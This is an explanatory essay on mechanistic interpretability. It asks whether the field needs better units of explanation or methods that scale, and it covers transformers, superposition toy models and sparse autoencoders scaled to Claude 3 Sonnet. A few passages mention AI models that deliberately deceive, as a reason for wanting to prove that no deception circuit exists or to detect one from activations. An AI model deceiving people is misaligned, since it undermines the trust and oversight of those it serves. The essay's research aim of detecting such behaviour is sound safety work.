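# Whether interpretability needs better basic units of explanation or methods that scale

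## What is being explained, and the two views of what is missing

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Developers design a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, rather than writing the network's rules themselves. The resulting network can translate or write software, but nobody can say how. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, an October 2023 announcement from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why its operations produce the behaviour they see.

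*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Nobody has come close to this for a large model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still lists incomplete explanations and poor scaling among the field's main limits.

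Researchers try to explain neural networks by breaking them into parts, but they disagree about what is missing. Some think these are the wrong parts. Others think the parts are fine, but that a large model has an enormous number of them to explain.

### The transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network inside modern language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. The stream starts as a fixed vector for that token and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part (the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), and each part computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

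$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final token's stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that the stream at any point is the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier layers have added, so an analyst can ask what each part contributed. The paper calls the stream a communication channel between layers because it does no processing of its own. Layers take from the stream and add to it by matrix multiplication, so an analyst can multiply one layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix to get the strength of the direct connection between them, however many layers lie in between.

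Attention moves information from one token to another. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. In each head, three matrices turn every token's stream into a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and the other tokens' keys determines how much weight each of those tokens gets. The head then mixes their values in those proportions, multiplies the mix by an output matrix and adds the result to the first token's stream. The query and key matrices therefore determine which tokens a head takes information from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what information it takes.

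The feed-forward part works on one token at a time. In its original form, it multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream's size. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. Elhage and colleagues say a layer typically has four neurons for each dimension of the stream, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension have already added to the stream.

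Current language models mostly use a gated version. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed it for transformers, and the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families took it up, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Written out for a single neuron $i$, with $x$ for the stream, it is

$$a_i = \mathrm{Swish}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

and the neuron adds $a_i d_i$ to the stream. The vectors $g_i$, $u_i$ and $d_i$ are the neuron's shares of three matrices, the gate, up and down projections. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones nearly to zero; it turns 3 into about 2.9 and −1.2 into about −0.3. So the gate opens or shuts the neuron, and the up-projection sets the strength and the sign. Whatever the input, the neuron can add only one thing to the stream, a positive or negative multiple of $d_i$. Shone and Dunlap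 (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, accordingly treat a neuron as one fixed vector that the context switches on.

All of these vectors and matrices consist of weights, which training sets and which then stay the same for every input. The stream, the queries and the $a_i$ are activations, which the network computes anew for each input. Researchers can look for parts in either, and they disagree about which to choose. Activations are easy to collect and show what the network has computed about a particular text, while the weights determine how it does the computation. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field mostly divides up the activations and pays little attention to how the weights produce them.

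If one rotates a transformer's residual stream, and rotates every matrix that touches it to match, the model behaves exactly as before, so nothing marks out the individual numbers in the stream as natural parts. In the middle of the feed-forward part, however, the nonlinear function acts on each number separately. This is usually called a privileged basis, the term Barez and colleagues use, and it made neurons the obvious first candidates for natural parts. Even so, Elhage and colleagues left the feed-forward layers out of most of their 2021 study and worked on attention-only models, because they had had much less success understanding those layers.

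### Four steps, with an invented example

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the object into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and check the hypotheses. The interactions deserve a separate step because their number grows much faster than the number of parts. With that change, there are four steps: the analyst chooses units, describes each one, connects them into circuits, and tests the result.

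Suppose a hypothetical model is given the prompt "She moved to Turin, where people speak" and assigns "Italian" a probability of 0.80. We want to know how it computes that probability.

An analyst must first decide what counts as a part of the model. The parts could be neurons and attention heads, which are already in the architecture. They could also be groups of neurons, pieces of the weight matrices, or directions in the residual stream, meaning weighted combinations of its numbers.

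The analyst next describes what the units respond to by running the model over a large body of text. Neuron A, in layer 5, has high activation on "Turin", "Naples" and "Bologna" and near-zero activation almost everywhere else. Neuron B, in layer 20, becomes active when a sentence that has mentioned Italy is about to name a language. Analysts usually arrive at such labels by collecting the passages on which a unit is most active and looking for what they share. This takes little effort, but it can mislead badly. Sharkey and colleagues recount an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which human annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the passages came from. They also note that arbitrary directions often yield plausible descriptions, so a good label is weak evidence that the unit is real. A description can also be based on a unit's downstream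 effects. B's output vector raises the score of "Italian", which fits its label.

A acts on the token "Turin" and B on the token "speak". A head in layer 12 carries the information from one to the other, placing a weight of 0.7 on "Turin". To find the strength of the path, the analyst multiplies A's output vector by the head's value and output matrices, then takes the dot product with B's gate vector. If this gives 1.5 and A's activation is 4, the path adds 4 × 0.7 × 1.5 = 4.2 to B's gate input. If the rest of the stream contributes −1.2, the gate input is 3.0, and an up-projection of 2 gives B an activation of about 5.7. Without A, the gate input would be −1.2 and B's activation about −0.6. A, the head, B and the connections between them form a circuit.

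So far this is only a story that fits the numbers. The test is ablation, which means switching a part off or replacing its activation and seeing what changes. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the effect of a unit $z$ on some measure $m$ of the output as

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2))$$

Here $z_1$ is the value the unit takes naturally on input $x$, and $z_2$ is the value the analyst imposes, which can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the unit's value on another prompt. If setting B to zero lowers the probability of "Italian" from 0.80 to 0.15, B's effect is 0.65.

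A sharper test replaces a value with one from another prompt. If the head carries the country, replacing its output with its output from the same sentence about Munich should change the prediction to "German". Atticus Geiger, in the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, explains the logic with sums. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone thinks it adds the first two before adding the third. The network runs once on 1, 2, 3 and again on 4, 5, 6. Replacing the first run's intermediate sum of 3 with the second run's 9 must change the first run's answer to 12, or the hypothesis is wrong.

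Success has two measures here, faithfulness and coverage. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation, run in place of the original, reproduces what the network does. If the analyst keeps A, the head and B, replaces all other neurons and heads with their averages, and still gets "Italian" at 0.60, the circuit has recovered three quarters of the probability. Coverage is the share of the model's computation that the explanation accounts for. If the invented model has 30 layers of 10,000 neurons, the analyst has described only two of its 300,000 neurons, on one kind of sentence. Published work has a milder form of the same problem. Barez and colleagues observe that most circuit-finding methods explain the choice of a single token, and that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace. The goal in dispute is a faithful account of the whole model.

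### Two diagnoses

Suppose the example goes wrong, and neuron A turns out to be active on chess commentary too.

If the chess has nothing to do with Italy, the label is false, and so is every connection the analyst drew from it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave the classic description of this problem in *Zoom In*, an essay on the image-recognition network InceptionV1. One of that network's neurons responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and explained that they are troublesome because, when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections, which nobody can consider individually.

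The first diagnosis is that this is generally the case, and that the network's computation does not divide along the lines of the units in use. If so, however much researchers describe, connect and test those units, they will not get an account that is faithful, readable and anywhere near complete. Further work of this kind will add less and less, and the field needs a better way of dividing networks.

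The second view is that the units are adequate, and that careful work on any one behaviour produces a faithful and readable explanation. On this view, the whole model remains unexplained only because researchers lack the compute, automation and engineering to repeat that work 300,000 times, or many millions of times.

The chess commentary could also support this second view. Suppose the analyst reads more closely and finds that every passage discusses the Italian Game, a chess opening. Then A was a good unit with a poor label, and a more careful describer, perhaps a machine, would have noticed the pattern. Olah and colleagues had a similar experience with neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other. These neurons baffled them at first but later seemed simple, because they help to find the edges of objects in front of a blurred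 background.

Sharkey and colleagues write that when an explanation fails its test, researchers must improve either the decomposition or the hypotheses about its parts. Researchers cannot tell from the failed test alone which needs improving, and this ambiguity explains much of why the disagreement has lasted.

### The positions as their holders stated them

The modern argument about units starts with *Zoom In*, from March 2020, in which Olah and colleagues made three claims that they labelled speculative. The first was that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, which may be individual neurons or combinations of them. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, and the third was that the same features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Their evidence for the first claim came from close studies of particular neurons.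 They gave seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. For the last argument, they set every weight of a replacement by hand and found that it largely mimicked the original.

Both sides can start from that essay. Someone who accepts features as the unit of explanation will want a way to extract them in bulk, while a skeptic can point out that "feature" never got a satisfactory definition. Olah and colleagues also compared their field to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as a science before its first paradigm, with no consensus on what it studies.

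By October 2023 Anthropic thought it had the method it needed to extract features. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. It split a layer of 512 neurons in a small transformer into more than 4,000 features. A human rater who did not know which were which rated the features far more interpretable than the neurons. On this basis Anthropic judged, for the first time, that the "next primary obstacle" to making sense of large models was "engineering rather than science". This was a fairly modest claim about what came next, and the evidence for it came from a very small model.

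*The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*, a 2024 recruiting post from Anthropic, describes such an obstacle. By then the team had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and found tens of millions of features. A sparse autoencoder has to see its training data in random order, and the data the team had to shuffle had reached 100 terabytes. In the team's first solution, every job read the whole dataset, which took hours and later days. The team then switched to shuffling in passes. Each extra pass makes a dataset 100 times larger manageable, so three passes can shuffle a petabyte. After that the team stopped thinking about shuffling. This example fits the second diagnosis literally, because the obstacle had a known kind of solution and people with the right skills removed it.

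*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, from January 2025, leans the other way, toward better units. It makes decomposition the first step of reverse engineering, and Sharkey and colleagues report broad agreement that how to divide networks correctly into atomic units "remains a central problem". Two of its authors worked at Anthropic, though a disclaimer says the review does not necessarily reflect each author's views. One of its complaints about sparse dictionaries is the compute they need, since a dictionary typically has more parameters than the layer it describes. Most of the others are conceptual. For example, there is no agreed definition of a feature, and a description with few active entries may not be interpretable.

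Lee Sharkey, the review's first author, went further that June in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025). Sharkey rejected the Kuhnian comparison that Olah and colleagues had drawn, and argued that the field took its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience. In Sharkey's account, the field has had two waves within that inherited paradigm. The first, from about 2012 to 2021, studied neurons and failed because of polysemanticity. The second, from 2022, studied dictionary features, and by 2025 it had accumulated enough unsolved anomalies to be in crisis. Sharkey suggested replacing features with mechanisms, which correspond to pieces of the network's weights, but conceded that the methods for finding them were not yet scalable or robust enough to prove the point.

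In a comment under Sharkey's post, Adam Shai replaced "parameter" with "activation" in its key passage, found that it read about as well, and asked what made weights so much more fundamental. Sharkey replied that the approach was meant only to fix the known anomalies, not to be a whole new paradigm, and would naturally resemble what came before. Shai's comment still points to a weakness in the first diagnosis, because it is much easier to show that the current units fail than to show that their replacements won't.

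In 2026 the two sides partly switched positions. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued that a network's neurons are legible building blocks after all, and that the job now is to run experiments on them at the scale AI agents allow. This is the second diagnosis, but with a different unit from the one Anthropic had in mind in 2023. The first diagnosis still has defenders. In November, *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argued that the field needs a clearer account of what computation in a network consists of, and that what look like implementation details are the real source of confusion.

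Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from seeking full understanding by decomposition. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described this goal as the team's historical focus and reported a substantial shift towards work that could help safety within six to eighteen months. Lindsey puts the needs of present-day safety work first among the reasons, so the shift is weak evidence for either diagnosis, though it fits a growing view that a full account may be unnecessary.

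### Evidence that would separate the two views

The most direct evidence is how an explanation's error changes as researchers enlarge a dictionary or add more described neurons. If the units are adequate, the error should keep falling at a rate that researchers could plot and extrapolate, and if they are wrong, it should level off somewhere above zero. However, Sharkey and colleagues point out that ever larger and sparser dictionaries end up with one entry per data point, which leaves no error and explains nothing. The error therefore has to fall while the explanation stays short enough to be useful.

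Larger models can also look tidier by one measure while leaving more neurons to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in its loss, a measure of prediction error, to 2.9 percent or less. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold.

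Repeated runs are a second source of evidence. A real part of the network should turn up however one looks for it, so if two dictionaries trained from different random starting points, or on different text, contain different units, some of those units must come from the method. Sharkey and colleagues mention dictionaries that generally lacked good entries for refusing harmful requests when trained on general pretraining text, but had them when trained on chat data. They call such dependence on the training data undesirable in a method that people hoped would find the fundamental units. Neurons pass this test automatically because finding them requires no training, so the fair comparison for neurons is between two separately trained networks.

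It is also unclear whether units found in small models persist in large ones. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four differently designed image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), but called this evidence anecdotal. If the pattern held everywhere, they thought, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features. If it mostly failed, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that those stopped changing every year. Failure would not refute the second diagnosis, but it would make scaling far more work, since researchers would have to start over with each new model. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its dictionary features were largely the same across different models, but those models were also small.

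Outsiders tend to care most about how interpretability tools compare with simple baselines. An explanation that has found the parts that matter should help people do some things better than simpler methods do. The usual baselines are prompting, further training, and probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to detect a concept from activations. Sharkey and colleagues regard a fair comparison of this kind as the highest standard, and in early 2025 they found that interpretability tools had not been consistently useful in one. Geiger doubts that dictionary features can ever win when the target is known in advance, because anyone who can state what a feature should do already has the data to train a better detector directly. Geiger also wants researchers to fix their criteria for success beforehand. A loss is harder to interpret than a win, because the tool may have the wrong units, or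 it may have good units but cover too little of the model.

The two diagnoses can both be partly right, because the choice of unit determines how much compute the rest of the analysis needs. Mueller and colleagues recommend looking for new units that better balance interpretability against the compute needed to find them. Neurons don't have to be found, and an analyst can go through them one at a time. Groups of neurons are much harder to search, since $n$ neurons form $2^n$ groups, and finding directions that don't line up with neurons requires an additional method. An ablation typically takes one run of the model, so testing every neuron of the invented 300,000-neuron model on one prompt takes 300,000 runs, and testing all pairs takes about 45 billion. Replacing the neurons with a hundred times as many dictionary features raises these figures to 30 million and about 450 trillion. Approximate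 methods reduce the compute considerably, but the proportions remain. A cleaner unit can thus make explanations easier to interpret but harder to compute, and a unit that is right in principle can be unusable on a model of any substantial size. This is roughly the position Sharkey reached on mechanisms in 2025.

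## Superposition: the argument that neurons are the wrong unit

Researchers who think neurons are the wrong unit explain why with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. If this is right, polysemantic neurons are to be expected, and studying them more carefully will not reveal a single meaning for each.

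The name "superposition" comes from *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues described a circuit in InceptionV1 that detects cars. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car signal across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Because the network already had a clean car neuron before it mixed cars with dogs, Olah and colleagues thought the mixing was in some sense deliberate. It left more neurons free for other uses, and a later layer could still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appeared together.

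### The argument

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) turns this observation into a general argument. It assumes that each feature has a direction in activation space, and that a layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. This format suits a network because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature with a single dot product.

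There are far more useful features than neurons. Language models store information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. A layer has too few neurons to dedicate one to each such person.

A network may be able to represent many more features than it has dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $m$. If two features have almost perpendicular directions, the presence of one looks like a faint trace of the other, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Interference does little harm if most features are absent from most inputs, since few are then present to interfere, and a nonlinear function can remove the faint traces. In exchange for the extra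 features, the network makes mistakes when the wrong features occur together.

The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that superposition requires sparse features and a task that tolerates small errors. It adds that frequent or safety-critical features may therefore need cleaner directions than rare ones.

If 10,000 neurons represent 100,000 features, the average neuron must help represent at least ten of them.

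### The toy model

To find out whether training would actually produce such an arrangement, Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ artificial features. Each is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover it:

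$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$, $b$ is a list of adjustable constants (the biases), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on features of higher importance $I_i$.

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. The loss is then roughly

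$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In a linear network, the rise in the second sum always outweighs the gain from representing an extra feature, so the network represents only the $m$ most important features. With the ReLU, and a single feature active at full strength, the second sum becomes $\sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$. Negative overlaps then add nothing to the sum, and with a negative bias, neither do small positive ones.

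Elhage and colleagues then varied the sparsity in a network with five features and two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network represented only the two most important features, each in its own dimension. At 80 percent sparsity it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

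When a toy model had two features and only one dimension, it represented the first feature alone, the second alone, or both in opposite directions. A small change in sparsity or importance could switch the network abruptly from one solution to another. Larger toy models arranged their features in triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes, though Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly a quirk of the setup.

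### Five features in two dimensions

In the pentagon, five unit vectors, A to E, are spaced 72° apart around a circle. The dot product is cos 72° = 0.309 for neighbours and cos 144° = −0.809 for non-neighbours. Let every bias be −0.309.

| Active features | Stage | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Readout | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| | After bias and ReLU | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
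| A and B | Readout | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| | After bias and ReLU | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | Readout | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| | After bias and ReLU | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the bias removes the traces at B and E and leaves A at reduced strength. Lengthening every vector by about 20 percent and setting the bias to −0.447 restores A to 1, though a feature weaker than 0.309 still disappears. The network also recovers two neighbours correctly when they are active together. But when A and C are active together, it outputs B, which is inactive, and neither A nor C.

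A better readout would not help, because A and C add up to a vector of length 0.618 that points exactly along B, the same vector that B alone would produce at strength 0.618. The best the network can do is decode the vector as its more likely cause, which is B alone if features are rare.

How well this works depends on how sparse the features are. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active on 5 percent of inputs. Two or more are then active together on about 2 percent of inputs, and the pentagon with the longer vectors has an average squared error of about 0.03, compared with about 0.14 for a network that gives two features their own dimensions and always guesses the average for the other three. If each feature is active half the time, two or more are active together on 81 percent of inputs. The pentagon's error rises to about 1.5, twice the 0.75 of the network with dedicated dimensions.

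### Computing with overlapping features

A real layer has to compute with its features as well as store them. To study this, Elhage and colleagues trained a layer of 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When every feature was always present, each neuron served just one feature. As features became rarer, neurons began to serve several features each, starting with the neurons that handled the least important features. Once each feature appeared in only one input in a thousand, all 40 neurons were highly polysemantic.

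This experiment is closer to the feed-forward part of a transformer, and it led Elhage and colleagues to suggest that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger and sparser ones. Later theory supports the idea that such simulation could be useful. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Hänni and colleagues proved that superposition helps a network emulate circuits efficiently.

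Many neurons in the toy models had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for several others. Such a neuron seems to represent a single feature if you look only at its strongest activations, because the other features show up only in the weaker ones. Elhage and colleagues had seen the same pattern in real language models.

### What the toy model leaves open

The toy model shows that superposition can improve a model's performance, and that ordinary training produces it when it does. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced the basic results. The Redwood researchers also found that the boundaries between the solutions looked quite different with other nonlinear functions.

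None of this shows that trained language models rely on superposition. The toy model assumes much of what is in dispute. It is given a list of separate, sparse features and trained to keep as many of them as possible. A language model is trained to predict text, and nobody has a list of the features it uses, if there is one. As *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) points out, the toy model also assumes that features are directions. Elhage and colleagues said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

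The best evidence in "Toy Models of Superposition" for a link to real networks was that the toy model's predictions matched what people had seen in real neurons. For instance, later layers of InceptionV1 have more polysemantic neurons, which makes sense if later layers detect rarer things. This is suggestive, but it is a fairly weak test because the hypothesis was invented to explain polysemantic neurons.

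### The evidence that persuaded the field

Most of the evidence from real networks against using neurons as the basic unit came from people and machines trying to label them. The best-known example was the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1. Visualisations showed that it responded to a cat's eyes and whiskers and to the shiny front of a car, rather than to something the two have in common.

Polysemanticity seemed worse in language models. Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that neurons in a small language model each responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. The same post describes a 2023 study of the Pythia models in which Gurnee and colleagues found many polysemantic neurons but could recover some concepts cleanly from small combinations of neurons. Recovering concepts this way bears more directly on superposition than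 finding polysemantic neurons does, because the hypothesis predicts that the combination will be clearer than the individual neurons.

*Towards Monosemanticity* reports blind ratings in which dictionary features were much easier to interpret than neurons. Anthropic divided each unit's activation range into equal intervals and sampled from all of them, so that the ratings would not rest only on the strongest activations. The rater, one of the authors, scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features. The score combined the rater's confidence in an explanation, its fit with the text and with the unit's effect on the output, and how specific it was. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature interval scored 12. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean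 text.

The gap is very large, but it comes from one person's ratings of a small sample from a one-layer model. That model had only 512 neurons for text of every kind, so if superposition is real, each neuron should respond to unusually many features. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how a large model's neurons would score.

OpenAI's study from the same year, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), covered far more neurons. It had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2, then scored each explanation by how well a model could predict the neuron's activations from it alone. Cammarata recalled in 2026 that about 1.7 percent of the neurons were interpretable by the study's most generous measure, which is roughly 5,200 of some 307,000. Even that count may be too high. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations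 of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates and little causal effect among the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in.

A low score here could mean that the neuron was hard to interpret or that the explainer was bad. But the result agreed with the other evidence at the time, and most researchers took it as further evidence that neurons were the wrong unit. In January 2026, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues) still started from "widespread polysemanticity" in language models. Cammarata argued that October that the field had misread the evidence.

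Even if the neurons are polysemantic, superposition may not be the cause. Anthropic tried to eliminate superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. A small example shows why. Suppose four equally likely features never occur together, each predicts a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model can predict the right token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features, even though the network doesn't store them separately.

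Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature. Barez and colleagues cite this result in their November 2026 survey and conclude that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact".

### Why a new unit would have to come first

If the hypothesis is true, most of the later steps of interpretability have to wait. A weight between two neurons makes sense only if the neurons do, which is why Elhage and colleagues thought the circuit work on InceptionV1 had been possible only where neurons were clean. Simple tools become unreliable too. Someone who checks whether a model's activations resemble those from known examples of deception may get a match merely because unrelated features overlap. Describing more neurons, or describing them faster, would not fix either problem. (Overlap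 can also leave spurious connections between the features themselves, a difficulty that Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider central to explaining whole models.)

For safety reasons, Elhage and colleagues also wanted to be able to say that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive someone. Showing that a model contains no circuit of some kind requires checking all the parts such a circuit could be made of. Without superposition, those parts are the neurons, but with it nobody has a complete list, and understanding any number of examples doesn't show what else the network contains. Elhage and colleagues therefore used "solving superposition" to mean finding any method that can list all of a model's features.

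It is less clear whether superposition would disappear in a large enough model. A larger model has more neurons to represent features with, but it may also represent more features. Elhage and colleagues left open whether the share of features in superposition would fall, stay constant or rise as models grow.

"Toy Models of Superposition" proposed two basic ways to deal with superposition, which researchers could also combine. The first was to train models without it. In the toy model, a penalty on activations was enough to remove superposition, though it raised the loss. The researchers expected a large drop in performance in real models, but hoped that designs that run only part of the network on each input might make the drop smaller. Anthropic abandoned this approach after experiments in which only one neuron was active at a time.

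The other approach was to leave the model as it is and search its activations for directions that represent features. This does no harm to the model, but the researcher doesn't know how many directions to look for. For a large language model, Elhage and colleagues imagined starting with a table of activations for millions of neurons across billions of tokens, and looking for perhaps a thousand times as many features as neurons. They called this a major engineering challenge. This approach led to sparse autoencoders.

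## Sparse dictionary features and what happened when they were scaled up

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Researchers can make the dictionary as large as their compute allows, so SAEs have been the most thorough test of the view that interpretability mainly needs to scale.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The input is one activation vector $x$, such as the residual stream at one token. The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias to each result and replaces negative numbers with zero. This gives every dictionary entry $i$ an activation $f_i$, which is zero for most entries. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction $d_i$ by its activation and adds up the results:

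$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise this loss, averaged over a great many activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which penalizes every active entry, with weight $\lambda$. The directions must have length one, since training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling every direction.

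Suppose $x$ is (1, 3) and a dictionary has three entries, A = (0.6, 0.8), B = (−0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, −1). The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each entry and adds a bias of −0.25, the decoder has no bias, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The dot products are 3, 1 and −3, so the activations are 2.75, 0.75 and 0. The decoder returns 2.75A + 0.75B = (1.05, 2.65). The squared error is 0.125 and the penalty is 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75, so the loss is 1.875.

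With activations of 3 and 1, the dictionary would rebuild $x$ exactly, but the penalty would rise to 2. Training therefore produces activations that are slightly too small, an effect called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reduced shrinkage by separating the selection of active entries from the estimation of their strength, and applying the penalty only to the selection. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, the resulting dictionaries needed about half as many active entries for a similar reconstruction.

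In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI kept only the $k$ largest encoder outputs, set the rest to zero and trained on the reconstruction error alone, without a penalty. In the example, $k = 2$ keeps A at 3 and B at 1 and rebuilds $x$ exactly, while $k = 1$ keeps only A and leaves a squared error of 1. This top-k method lets researchers choose the number of active entries directly, but every token gets the same number, however simple or complicated it is.

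Finding the sparsest exact reconstruction of a vector is intractable for large dictionaries. Anthropic chose an autoencoder partly because it is a fairly weak method, about as powerful as the model's own feed-forward layers. A stronger algorithm might extract features that the model itself cannot recover from its activations.

### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023, Anthropic trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer. The features it reported included ones for DNA sequences, legal language, HTTP requests and Hebrew text. Training on more data made the features look sharper, but the researchers never found a satisfactory measure of a dictionary's overall quality.

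Many people doubted that the method would work on a model in everyday use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the network. Many entries in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

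| Dictionary entries | Share dead | Live entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

All three dictionaries averaged fewer than 300 active entries per token and explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The largest had 32 times as many entries as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live entries.

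Templeton and colleagues chose the training settings using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller runs. The compute needed is proportional to the number of entries times the number of training steps. With compute divided optimally between the two, the loss fell roughly as a power of compute, and the optimal number of entries grew somewhat faster than the optimal number of steps. These trends made dictionary training predictable enough to plan, as language-model training already was.

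The best-known feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to descriptions of the bridge in several other languages and to pictures of it, although the dictionary's training data contained no images. When the researchers held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

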